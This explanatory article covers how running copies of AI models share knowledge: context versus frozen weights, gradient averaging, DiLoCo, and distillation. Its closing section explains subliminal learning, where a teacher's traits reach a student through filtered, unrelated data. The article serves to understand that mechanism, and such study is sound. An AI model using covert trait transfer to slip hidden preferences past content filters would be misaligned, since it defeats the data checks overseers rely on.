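# How AI instances pass learned knowledge to one another

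## What an AI instance knows and where that knowledge is stored

Knowledge transfer between AI instances means passing what one running copy of an AI model has learned to other running copies. Companies that offer large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots and coding assistants, run many copies of each model at once, and the copies work on different tasks for different people. All copies of a model start with the same abilities, but what one learns while working does not automatically reach the others. Engineers have built several ways to share it, such as copying the model's internal numbers, training a new model on what older ones wrote, or simply leaving a text file for the next copy to read.

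Identical networks can in principle share what they learn by exchanging the numbers that encode it. The neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has stressed this advantage over human brains. But deployed copies exchange nothing by default, and where a model stores its knowledge helps explain why.

### Weights and context

A neural network is a web of simple units. Each connection between two units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the other. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them little by little until the network's outputs become useful. *Teaching AI to learn*, an early 2026 article in the magazine Transformer, defines learning as this updating of weights and cites an estimate that Google's Gemini 3 Pro has about a trillion of them. The developer saves the weights at intervals during training, and each saved version is called a checkpoint. The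 developer then picks one checkpoint, tests it and puts it into service.

The file does not change after that. In April 2024, when users complained that Anthropic's Claude 3 had got worse since its launch, Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that nothing could have drifted, because tens of thousands of identical servers were all loading the same static file. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced the reply.

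An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own context and task. The context is the text that the instance can read while it works. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that means the user's instructions, the files the agent has opened and its own earlier replies. Anthropic describes this as everything Claude knows about the session. The context has a size limit, which is a million tokens (words or pieces of words) for Anthropic's recent models.

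An AI instance draws on its weights, which hold what the model learned in training and are the same in every copy, and on its context, which holds what has happened since the session began and is available only to that instance. In *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution* (Windows on Theory, 2026), an OpenAI alignment researcher, writing personally, observes that instances have separate contexts and no shared memory, and that many exist only briefly, working on a subtask without ever learning how it fits into the larger job. Contexts are separate even within a single piece of work. When Claude Code delegates research to a subagent, a second instance that works for the first, the subagent reads the files in its own context and returns a summary with a few technical details.

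An instance can also lose context before a session ends. When a long session approaches the context limit, Claude Code replaces the conversation with a summary, and the instance loses any detail the summary omits. Claude Code then reloads up to five recently changed files, but it includes only a reference to the location of any file longer than 5,000 tokens.

### A fault in a library

Suppose a coding agent is working on a company's billing program. The program uses an open-source library that writes records to disk in batches, and the agent's tests show that the last batch sometimes goes missing. The agent checks its own code first, then the disk, then the test. After forty minutes, it opens the library's source and finds that the library closes the file before writing the final batch when the number of records is an exact multiple of the batch size. The documentation doesn't mention this.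 Adding one line that writes all pending records to disk before the file closes fixes the problem.

By now the instance knows that the library drops a batch, how to work around this, and which three guesses were wrong. It may also be better at recognising this type of fault from its symptom. The workaround is saved in the edited program, where anyone with access can read it. The rest is only in the context and is lost when the session ends.

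Tomorrow three thousand other instances of the same model, working for other companies, will use the same library and lose the same batch. None of them has read the first agent's session. If each needs forty minutes, they will spend a total of two thousand hours finding the same line of code.

Products partly address this problem. According to Anthropic, each Claude Code session begins with a fresh context window, but the program loads instruction files written by people and notes that Claude saved in earlier sessions. This arrangement handles the library fault poorly. Claude's notes leave out whatever it could work out again from the code, and the documentation gives debugging fixes as an example. A fault in somebody else's library might be an exception, but the note would still stay on one machine, in the folder for one project, and the three thousand other instances would never see it.

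### Frozen weights, continual learning and forgetting

The first agent's discovery can't go straight into the weights because AI companies normally freeze a model's weights before deploying it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the usual order as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Telling a chatbot that it did a good job doesn't change its weights. The developer may collect such reactions and train a new version on them, but that is a separate step, and users can spend months with the old version before the new one arrives.

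Companies have decent reasons for this. Safety testers examine one fixed version of a model, and their findings hold only as long as users get that version. A model that updated itself after every conversation would also be easy to corrupt, since hostile users could teach it whatever they liked. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) adds that updates require training infrastructure and a new round of evaluation each time, and that they risk damaging old abilities. It reports that many organisations cannot afford this, so an agent usually ends its service no better at the job than when it started.

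Tablan and colleagues gave agents 97 simulated customer-service tasks at a bank, with about 700 policy documents to search, and ran the whole set four times. An agent built on the open-weights model Mistral Large, keeping nothing between rounds, solved about six tasks per round and did no better in the fourth than in the first. Claude Sonnet 5, also keeping nothing, solved about a quarter of the tasks per round and did not improve either. An agent that keeps nothing can improve only by luck, so these flat results serve as a baseline for measuring how much is lost when lessons are not saved. When Sonnet 5 could save lessons from corrected failures, it went from 26 solved tasks in the first round to 48 in the fourth. Tablan and colleagues work for the company that makes the memory system in the test, which is a reason for some caution about the size of the gain, but not about the flat results.

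Continual learning is the lasting improvement of a deployed system from its own experience, without losing what it could already do. Writers disagree on how much the term covers. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative counts only changes to the weights, and regards a chatbot that recalls a user's name as just looking it up. Tablan and colleagues apply the term to an agent whose stored lessons grow while its weights stay fixed. *Memento-Skills* (2026) describes a similar system but calls the process deployment-time learning, to distinguish it from pre-training on a large body of data and fine-tuning on a smaller one, which both change the weights. The broader sense is more useful for comparing channels, provided one tracks where the improvement is stored. The location matters because a developer can delete a bad entry from a store, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a bad habit from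 a trillion weights.

The main technical obstacle to learning in the weights is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities when a network trains on new material. A network spreads everything it knows across the same weights, so training that adjusts them to fit new examples also moves them away from the values that worked for the old ones. Ordinary training avoids this problem by having all the examples available from the start. Soltoggio, Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues (2024) explain in *A collective AI via lifelong learning and sharing at the edge* that the problem arises when different kinds of data arrive one after another, as experience does on the job. If a developer trained the coding model heavily on only the missing batch, it might learn to write out pending records everywhere and get worse at tasks unrelated to files. Its refusals of dangerous requests would also be at risk,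 because they depend on the same weights.

Researchers first saw the effect in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and Transformer reports some evidence that it may be worse in larger language models. Human brains seem to avoid it because the hippocampus stores new memories quickly and with little overlap, while the neocortex changes slowly. People disagree about how soon AI will have something comparable. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" that would take more than a few years to solve, whereas Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted a satisfying solution during 2026. In July 2026, Tablan and colleagues were still describing agents whose owners rarely or never update the weights.

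### How human groups accumulate knowledge

People forget too, and they die, yet human knowledge has grown for tens of thousands of years. Anthropologists call this cumulative culture. Over generations, learners keep and improve what others found, until no single person could recreate it in a lifetime. *Innovation in the collective brain* (Muthukrishna and Henrich, 2016) argues that inventions come less from lone geniuses than from networks of people who copy, combine and slightly alter one another's ideas. On this collective brain hypothesis, what a group knows depends on how many learners it has, how well connected they are and how faithfully they copy. It also depends on variation, because a few copying errors turn out to be improvements.

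Joseph Henrich had earlier put the idea into a mathematical model, in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004). The online tutorial *Model 9* illustrates it with fishhooks, which are hard to make. Every learner tries to copy the best maker alive. Most fall short, typically by an amount α, but their results scatter with a spread β, and now and then somebody beats the master. That person becomes the master for the next generation. With N learners, and the bell-like but lopsided distribution (the Gumbel distribution) that Henrich chose, the best skill changes in each generation by an average of

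β (ln N + 0.577) − α

When this is positive the craft improves, and when it is negative the group slowly loses it. A group needs about 83 learners to keep its skill from declining if the typical shortfall is five times the spread, and about 616 if it is seven times the spread. The effect of group size is logarithmic, so going from a thousand learners to a million adds just 6.9 β per generation, while any improvement in copying accuracy adds its full amount. The exact formula assumes a Gumbel distribution, but Muthukrishna and Henrich cite later analysis by Kobayashi and Aoki which found that the link between group size and skill holds for other distributions too.

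N in this model is the number of people whose skill a learner can see, which may be far below the number alive. Muthukrishna and Henrich review three sets of laboratory experiments that support this. In these, skill at a fairly complex task built up over successive groups of participants when each newcomer could learn from several predecessors. In one set, the first group consisted of experts, and the chains with fewer teachers lost the skill faster and settled at a lower level. Extra teachers add little if a task is so easy that anyone can copy it perfectly, and if everyone watches everyone, all may settle on the same solution and stop producing variety. The one-line workaround for the library is easy to copy, so a single good source would be enough for all three thousand instances, provided they could reach it. The knack for spotting such faults is harder to copy, more like the fishhook.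 Without any channel between instances, each is effectively a group of one, so weak continual learning might leave a huge AI population with less shared knowledge than its size would lead us to expect.

### Five questions to ask of every channel

A channel is any route by which something one instance has learned changes what another can do. Soltoggio and colleagues list open problems for any collective of learning machines, including what the members should exchange and when, how one agent among millions can tell what is relevant to it, and how it can learn new things without forgetting old ones. For AI instances, these problems reduce to five questions.

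Knowledge can pass from one AI instance to another as text, such as a note that the library drops its last batch. It can also pass as outputs, such as the record of the whole debugging session, which another model can train on. The other two forms are updates, which are changes to the weights that one copy computed from its own data, and the complete weights.

If a note gives only the extra line of code and not the symptom it fixes, an instance that sees a missing batch may never connect the two. The full record includes the symptom and the three wrong guesses, but it takes far more reading.

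Another instance could read a note seconds after it is written, but a new version of the model may be months away, and by then the knowledge may be out of date. If the library's maintainers repair the fault next week, a model that learns the workaround in the spring will add an unnecessary line to everybody's programs.

Knowledge may be available only to later sessions on the same machine, to the rest of a team or company, or to every instance of the model. Text can also be used by a different model, which is generally not true of raw weights. Sometimes the barrier is legal rather than technical, since the billing program belongs to a customer who may not want its contents shared outside their organization.

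In Henrich's model, progress depends on learners picking the best maker to copy. If three thousand agents meet the fault, not all of them will diagnose it correctly. Some will blame the disk, and a few will confidently write that down. The choice of which account to pass on may fall to the agent that did the work, a human reviewer, a filtering program or a training procedure that rewards whatever passed the tests. If the choice is bad, a faster channel with a longer reach spreads the wrong diagnosis to more instances.

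## Copying weights and averaging updates during training

Any machine with enough memory can load a copy of a checkpoint. A model with a trillion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up two terabytes, which a link carrying 100 gigabits per second (Gbps) would transfer in under three minutes. The copy is identical to the original, so it has every ability the original learned, including skills nobody could write down, and every mistake. One source can send copies to any number of receivers, and the time this takes doesn't depend on how long the model was trained.

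Brains can't share knowledge this way, because what a brain has learned depends on its particular cells. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton calls digital models immortal because the same weights can run on other hardware when the first machine breaks. Knowledge tied to one physical device is lost when that device fails, unless a newer device has learned to mimic its outputs, a process Hinton describes as slow and painful.

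However, copying weights does not combine what two models know. Suppose two copies of a model train separately for a week, one on medical papers and the other on court rulings. Loading the medical checkpoint onto both machines overwrites what the other copy learned from the rulings.

### Averaging gradients

Developers avoid this problem by combining what the copies learn at every step of training. They need many machines anyway, because one would take far too long to process the training text. They usually use data parallelism, which *Agora* (2026), a paper on training models over the internet, describes as replicating the model and splitting each batch of data across the replicas.

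1. All m copies start with the same weights, w.
2. Each copy reads a different share of the batch and measures its prediction error.
3. Each copy computes a gradient, which gives, for every weight, how steeply the error rises as that weight increases.
4. The machines exchange their gradients and average them:

   g = (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₘ) / m

5. Every copy makes the same change, w → w − ηg, where η is a small number called the learning rate. The copies are identical again and go on to the next batch.

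If the shares are the same size, g equals the gradient a single machine would compute from the whole batch. Optimizers in real systems also use earlier gradients, but the exchange works the same way.

Suppose two copies of a model, A and B, each have two weights, both zero. The model multiplies two inputs by the weights and adds the results. Copy A trains on the inputs (1, 0), for which the right answer is 4, and copy B trains on (0, 1), for which the right answer is 2. Both predict 0. If the error is half the squared difference, A's gradient is (−4, 0), B's is (0, −2) and the average is (−2, −1). With the learning rate η set to 1, both copies move to (2, 1). A now predicts 1 for B's example, halfway to the right answer, although A never trained on that example. A predicts 2 for its own example, also halfway, whereas it would have reached 4 in one step if it had trained alone. After five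 steps on the same data, both copies have the weights (3.875, 1.9375).

Now suppose that A and B see the same input, but A's data gives the answer as 4 and B's as −4. Their gradients cancel and neither copy learns anything. Learners in Henrich's fishhook model improve by picking out the best maker, while averaging counts every copy's update equally, whether its data is right or wrong. Averaging works because most of the training text is consistent on most things, so errors tend to cancel and shared patterns add up.

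### Hinton's trillion bits

In a 2026 interview on the Big Technology Podcast, excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton described copies that each see different data, work out how to change their weights, and then all adopt the average. With a trillion connections, he said, they exchange "of the order of a trillion bits". A human sentence carries roughly 100 bits, according to a summary of his lecture *AI and Our Future* on the website Stellar Moments. At that rate, a trillion bits is ten billion sentences, which would take about 1,600 years to hear at one every five seconds, day and night. In the same summary, two digital agents share only a billion bits, presumably because Hinton had a smaller model in mind.

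A trillion bits is, if anything, a low estimate of the traffic, since a trillion weights at 16 bits each make 16 trillion bits. But the size of a gradient depends on the number of weights, not on how much the copy has learned. A copy that had read one sentence would send as many numbers as a copy that had read a library, and two copies that had read the same page would exchange just as many while learning nothing from each other.

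A gradient can be much larger than the text it is computed from. In *DiLoCo*, Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained a model with 150 million weights on batches of 512 passages, each 1,024 tokens long. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, each token takes at most 15 bits to specify, so a whole batch contains less than 8 million bits. A gradient for that model, at 16 bits per weight, is 2.4 billion bits, about 300 times the size of the batch. Since every copy already has the same weights, the gradient can't give them more new information than the text would.

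A model can also store only a limited amount of information. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random strings, which have no patterns to generalize from, and measured how much the models shortened a description of the strings. The savings stopped growing at about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight, so most of the bits in a weight file hold no retrievable facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reviews this and an earlier estimate, and puts the range at 2 to 4 bits per weight.

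The largest model that Morris and colleagues tested had 1.5 billion weights. If their figure of 3.6 bits per weight holds for a model with a trillion weights, that model can store 3.6 trillion bits from its entire training, which is less than a single copy sends in one 16-bit gradient. Over a run of 100,000 steps, for example, the average step could add no more than 36 million lasting bits. That is about 28,000 times less than a trillion bits, but by Hinton's count of 100 bits per sentence it still equals 360,000 sentences, so digital copies keep a huge advantage over speech.

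The hundred bits are also a poor measure of learning. A sentence as short as "The library closes the file before it writes the last batch" can save a coding agent forty minutes, because the agent already knows what files and batches are.

### Many local steps, one shared update

Exchanging gradients at every step requires very fast links, so developers usually put all the machines in one building. *Agora* gives speeds of hundreds of gigabytes per second inside a server and tens between servers. Links between cities are usually much slower. Douillard and colleagues therefore looked for a way for the copies to communicate less often.

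In their method, DiLoCo, each worker is a group of machines that trains one copy of the model. It starts from the shared weights w and trains on its own data for H steps without contacting the others. By then the workers have different weights, w₁ to wₘ. They average their changes:

Δ = [(w − w₁) + (w − w₂) + … + (w − wₘ)] / m

A second, "outer" optimizer treats Δ as a gradient and uses it to update w. It has momentum, so each update also moves partly in the direction of earlier ones. Every worker then loads the new w and starts another round. With H set to 1 and plain gradient descent throughout, the method is the same as ordinary data parallelism. With many local steps and no momentum in the outer update, it becomes federated averaging, an older technique for parties that want to keep their data private. Averaging only once, at the end, is a way of merging separately trained models.

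The 2023 experiment used eight workers and 500 local steps, so the workers communicated 500 times less than in data-parallel training. The model reached a perplexity of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for data-parallel training on the same amount of text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Douillard and colleagues also sorted the text by topic to give each worker a different kind. The model learned more slowly at first, but the final result was about as good as with a random split. Copies can therefore specialise for hundreds of steps and still pool what they learned.

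The averaging is no longer exact, since after its first local step each worker computes gradients from weights that no other worker has. In the two-weight example, A would finish its 500 steps at (4, 0) and B at (0, 2), and a plain average would put both at (2, 1), where a single data-parallel step had put them. Real workers read new text at every step and so waste much less, but some waste remains. Perplexity was 2.9% higher when workers communicated every 1,000 steps than when they communicated every 50. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) argues that the method's savings come with poorer aggregation.

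DiLoCo also made every worker wait for the slowest. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (April 2026) removed that constraint in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. They divided the model into 24 parts and sent one at each step while training continued. A central program combines the changes from whichever workers are ready, giving more weight to those that have processed more text. It can proceed with only one worker, but waits briefly for others if there is time. A worker that has crashed copies the weights and optimizer state of a healthy one, then applies the updates it missed in the meantime.

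In *Decoupled DiLoCo*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) simulated training a model with 5 billion weights across eight data centres, and calculated how much bandwidth would keep the chips computing 95% of the time. Data-parallel training needed 198 Gbps and Decoupled DiLoCo needed 0.84 Gbps. In real training runs with Google's Gemma 4 models, they report average benchmark scores of 64.1% for Decoupled DiLoCo and 64.4% for the conventional method. They also trained a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 Gbps, more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization. They call that speed comparison somewhat contrived, because a serious conventional run would have had more bandwidth set aside for it.

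The averages are nearly equal, but some individual results differ. With 2 billion weights and a small amount of training text, the Decoupled DiLoCo model scored slightly lower than its conventional counterpart on text benchmarks (54.4 against 55.1). With fifty times more text, it scored slightly higher (64.9 against 64.5). After identical fine-tuning, the 5-billion-weight Decoupled DiLoCo model scored lower than its conventional counterpart on a test of knowledge (18.6 against 21.4) but higher on mathematics problems (35.4 against 23.8). These differences may well be noise, but they are a reason not to assume that models with equal average scores have learned the same things.

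Other designs also reduce communication. In *DES-LOC*, Iacob, Sani and colleagues (2026) synchronized the weights and the optimizer's running averages on separate schedules. This cut communication 170-fold compared with data-parallel training in experiments on models with up to 1.7 billion weights.

### How many bits the copies need

The copies sent about 96 times less data than the conventional run, if that run sends 16-bit gradients. Each weight crosses the network once every 24 steps instead of at every step, and each change takes 4 bits instead of 16. The required bandwidth fell further, from 198 to 0.84, a factor of about 236, because a narrower link is enough if the data can flow while the chips are computing. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) point out in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* that this overlap leaves the amount of data unchanged.

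Roughly 99% of the bits in the conventional exchange therefore made no measurable difference to the benchmark average. A full compressed update for a trillion weights is still 4 trillion bits, so Hinton's order of magnitude is right for the size of one message, but it is a poor measure of what the copies learn from one another, since they end up about equally capable after exchanging a hundredth as many bits.

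The traffic can't shrink indefinitely. Douillard, Rush and colleagues trained a model with 2 billion weights at four levels of compression, with frequent simulated hardware failures:

| Bits per value | Increase in prediction error | Average text score |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | baseline | 55.4 |
| 4 | 0.09% | 55.3 |
| 2 | 32% | 42.6 |
| 1 | 83% | 37.3 |

A better code might use fewer than 4 bits per value. Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, simulated training over long-distance fibre and found that a tiny network trained to completion needed 5 bits per value. A language model with 70 million weights trained just as well with 1 bit, or even with random noise as strong as the update itself. But that result came from a single run that stopped early in training, when almost any update in roughly the right direction helps, and Reddy concludes only that training needs between 1 and 5 bits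 per value.

Reddy's simulations also show that rough updates are safe only if every copy applies the same rough update. When the central hub applied the exact update and the sites applied a version rounded to 4 bits, the tiny network's error was 1.8% above normal after 40 rounds and 86% above normal after 640. The difference was too small to matter in one exchange, but it built up until the copies were no longer computing changes to the same model. The extra error disappeared when the hub applied the rounded version too.

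All of these copies were in training. Hinton uses the argument to explain why chatbots like GPT-4 can learn thousands of times more than any one person, and it works well there, because many copies did read different text before the model's release. It doesn't apply to the three thousand coding agents that run into the same library fault, because their weights are frozen. They compute no gradients, so they have no updates to send, even though their weights are identical and the 12-billion-weight run suggests that ordinary links between data centres could carry the updates. To pool the agents' discoveries in this way, the developer would have to turn their sessions into training data and resume training, which would bring back the problems of forgetting and safety testing that led companies to freeze the weights.

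## Distillation: training one model on another's outputs

Exchanging gradients works only between models with identical weights, and frozen instances don't compute gradients. Distillation avoids both limits by passing on outputs instead. A student model trains until it responds as a teacher model does, even if the two store the knowledge differently. The student can be much smaller than the teacher, have a different design or belong to another company. Hinton helped develop the method but considers it slow compared with copying weights.

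### Soft targets

Large networks, and groups of networks that pool their predictions, are accurate but take a lot of computation to run. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) looked for a way to transfer what these models have learned to one small network. They pointed out that the probabilities a trained classifier gives to wrong answers contain information that the correct label doesn't. For example, an image of a BMW has only a tiny chance of being mistaken for a garbage truck, but that mistake is still much more likely than mistaking it for a carrot.

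A classifier computes a score, called a logit, for each possible answer. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities p:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, normally 1. Suppose the teacher's logits for the picture are 10 for BMW, 4 for garbage truck and 0 for carrot.

| Answer | Label | Teacher, T = 1 | Teacher, T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | 1 | 0.9975 | 0.766 |
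| Garbage truck | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.171 |
| Carrot | 0 | 0.00005 | 0.063 |

At a temperature of 1 the truck is 55 times as likely as the carrot, but both probabilities are so close to zero that they hardly affect training. At a temperature of 4 the student can't match the teacher without learning that a BMW looks more like a truck than like a carrot. The student computes its own probabilities q at the same temperature, and training reduces the cross-entropy

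L = −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ

which is lowest when q equals p. After training, the student goes back to a temperature of 1.

Hinton and colleagues tried this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the 10,000 test images. A smaller network made 146 errors when trained on the labels alone, and 74 when also trained to match the large network's soft targets. They then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. It still recognised 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test, and 98.6% of them after they corrected a single number that had made it answer "3" too rarely. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities that the large network assigned to "3" when shown other digits.

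Distillation can also combine what several models have learned, which copying weights can't. Hinton and colleagues trained ten speech-recognition networks from different random starting weights. A single network classified 58.9% of short slices of audio correctly, and averaging the ten networks' predictions raised this to 61.1%. A single student network trained on the averaged predictions reached 60.8%.

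### Written answers and synthetic data

Each time a language model writes a token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens and 16 bits per probability, the full set of probabilities for one token, called a soft target, takes about 800,000 bits, or about 50,000 times as many as it takes to identify the token. *DIAL-OPD* (2026) notes that these full distributions take a lot of bandwidth to send and space to store. Customers who rent a model usually can't get the full distributions.

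The cheaper form of distillation needs only text. The teacher writes an answer y to a prompt x, and training raises the probability that the student would write the same tokens:

L = −Σₜ log q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* explains that training on text sampled from the teacher has, on average, the same objective as training on soft targets. If the teacher would choose one word 70% of the time and another 30%, the student sees them in those proportions over many samples, but it needs more examples than it would if it were given the probabilities directly. The text can also include the teacher's reasoning. For the library that drops its last batch, it could contain the three wrong guesses and the tests that ruled them out, so the student would practise finding the bug as well as fixing it.

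Synthetic data is training text that a model wrote, so most training on it is large-scale distillation. A well-known early case used DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Two older open models from Alibaba's Qwen family, with 7 and 14 billion weights, were trained on 800,000 examples from R1. According to Thinking Machines Lab, they scored 55.5% and 69.7% on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition for American school students. A newer Qwen model with 8 billion weights scored 86% after training on outputs from a later version of R1.

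More training text brings steadily smaller gains. When Thinking Machines Lab trained a Qwen model on answers to 400,000 prompts from a public collection, the model reached 60% on the same test. The lab estimated that reaching 70% this way would take about 2 million prompts, five times as many.

### Scoring the student's own attempts

A teacher's text covers only the situations the teacher gets into. When the student makes a mistake that the teacher never makes, it has to continue from a situation its training text didn't cover, so further mistakes become more likely. On-policy distillation addresses this by training the student on text it generates itself.

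1. The student attempts a problem.
2. The teacher reads the attempt and computes, at each position, how likely it would have been to write the same token.
3. Each token yₜ earns a reward, where p is the teacher's probability and q the student's:

   rₜ = log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − log q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

4. Training makes tokens with positive rewards more likely and tokens with negative rewards less likely.

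If the student had a 40% chance of writing a word and the teacher only 0.1%, the reward is about −6. If the student's chance was 10% and the teacher's 50%, the reward is about +1.6. The reward with its sign flipped, averaged over the student's attempts, is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the two models differ, which is zero when they match.

In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, a student model answered a question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The correct answer is zero, because the ice melts, but the student treated the question as plain arithmetic. The teacher's scores penalised the tokens that began each wrong line of reasoning, but hardly penalised the wrong final answer, which was predictable from the reasoning before it. Ordinary reinforcement learning only marks the final answer right or wrong, so it can't show where the reasoning went wrong.

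On-policy distillation used much less compute than the alternatives. The Qwen team started with a model that scored 55.0% on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in about 1,800. Thinking Machines Lab estimated that on-policy distillation takes 9 to 30 times less compute than continued training on teacher text, but that estimate relies on its extrapolation to 2 million prompts, and the company sells a service for this kind of training.

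The forms differ in the access to the teacher that they need:

| Form | Who writes the text | What the teacher supplies | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft targets | Anyone | A probability for every possible token | Logits, and a vocabulary that matches the student's |
| Written answers | The teacher | Text | Text only, which the student's developer can save and reuse |
| On-policy | The student | A probability for each token the student wrote | A running teacher that can score text throughout training |

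Some on-policy systems also use the full probabilities, but *DIAL-OPD* reports that recent open models score only the tokens the student wrote, to save memory and traffic. Distillation is harder between model families that split the same sentence into different tokens. *Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier* (2026) extends on-policy distillation to such pairs. A student can also have several teachers. *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a set-up in which a router sends each problem to a specialist in its field, and one student learns from all the specialists. In self-distillation, which can teach a model new tasks, the teacher is a copy of the student with extra information in its context.

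However, on-policy distillation is poor at teaching new facts. If none of the student's attempts identify the library as the cause, there is no correct diagnosis to reward. Thinking Machines Lab therefore trains the student on written text first, so that it can produce the relevant tokens, and then uses the teacher's scores.

### What students fail to learn

A small student may be too small to learn everything the teacher has learned. When Hinton and colleagues shrank the student to 30 units per layer, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked better than higher ones. They took this to mean that a very small network does better when it ignores the teacher's finest distinctions.

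A stronger teacher doesn't always help. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* found that the teacher and student need compatible ways of reasoning, and that the teacher must have abilities the student hasn't encountered in training. Two teachers from the same family, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion weights, were indistinguishable to the student.

Style is easier to pass on than competence. Thinking Machines Lab cites *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) for the finding that students can pick up a teacher's confident manner without its factual accuracy. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri et al., 2026) reports a similar problem. Training a 1.7-billion-weight Qwen model on the scores of an 8-billion-weight one raised the student's average on three mathematics competitions from 37.2% to 39.2%, though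 its score on one fell slightly. When the teacher could also see a worked solution to each problem, the student's average instead fell to 35.0%.

A teacher that has the solution rarely needs words like "wait" or "maybe", which reasoning models write before they check a step. Its scores penalised such words, and the students learned to write shorter answers with less checking, even though they didn't have the solution. Similarly, a teacher that already knows the cause of the library fault would go straight to it, and a student that copied this might stop testing its guesses about faults that neither model had seen.

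Abilities that the prompts never exercise also tend not to transfer. When the student in the MNIST experiment saw only 7s and 8s, it got 47.3% of the test digits wrong, or 13.2% after correcting for its tendency to answer "7" or "8". That is still impressive for a network that had never seen the other eight digits, but much worse than when only the 3s were missing. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) taught a teacher network to recognise both digits and clothes, then trained it to confuse trousers with sandals. A student with the same starting weights was trained to match the teacher's outputs for digits only. When both were convolutional networks, a common design for images, the student picked up essentially none of the confusion. With a narrow network of a simpler design, the student's confusion rate was about 41% of the teacher's, and wider versions passed on less. A developer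 who wants a particular skill to transfer should therefore include prompts that exercise it.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Language models can pass on some traits through text unrelated to those traits. Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes the main experiment, in which a teacher model told to love owls writes sequences of numbers and a filter removes anything that refers to the trait. A student model trained on the numbers then names the owl as its favourite animal more often. The effect also occurs with computer code and written reasoning.

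Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical reason. Suppose that teacher and student start from the same weights, and the teacher takes one small gradient step, Δ, which reduces its error on some task. The student then takes one small gradient step towards matching the teacher's outputs, on any inputs at all. Let the matrix J describe how those outputs change with the weights. The teacher's step has changed the outputs by about JΔ, and if the student minimises half the squared difference, its own step is ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the learning rate. The overlap between the two steps is

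Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η |JΔ|² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's step. To a first approximation, the student's error on the teacher's task falls or stays the same.

The two-weight model from the gradient example also shows why the shared start matters. The teacher starts at (0, 0), trains on the input (1, 0) with a target of 4, and moves to (4, 0). A student that also starts at (0, 0) trains only on the input (1, 1), for which the teacher outputs 4. With a learning rate of 0.5, the student moves to (2, 2). It now outputs 2 for (1, 0), halfway to the correct output, although it never trained on that input. The same training moves a student that starts at (4, 4) to (2, 2), which changes its output for (1, 0) from the correct 4 to 2. If either student had trained only on (0, 1), its output for (1, 0) wouldn't have changed. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026)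 describes the same limit in larger networks, where transfer stops if the outputs for the student's training inputs depend on the weights in a sufficiently different way.

The theorem covers a single training step, but real training takes thousands. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested a full training run. They gave a digit-recognition network three extra outputs with no assigned meaning, then trained a student to match only those outputs on images of random noise. The student then classified 55% of real digits correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing. Its training steps were nearly at right angles to those that would improve digit recognition, but had a small component in that direction 78% of the time. When Kitkana and Arora removed that component, accuracy fell to 10%.

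Blank and colleagues traced the owl effect to a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that shifts a model's internal activity towards a trait. Instructing the teacher to love an animal affects it much as this vector would, and the student learns a similar vector as it imitates the teacher's numbers. Different models represent the same concept with different vectors, which would explain why the trait passes poorly between them. Preferences for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no effective vector in the Qwen model they tested, and didn't pass to the student at all.

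Researchers disagree about whether a shared start is necessary. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that it is. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found transfer without it in small Pythia models with 160 million weights. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students acquired a stronger preference than any control student, and the median gain among these was 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the training text both differed, 19% of students did, with a median gain of 0.8 points. A shared start therefore seems to make transfer much stronger, but it isn't required.

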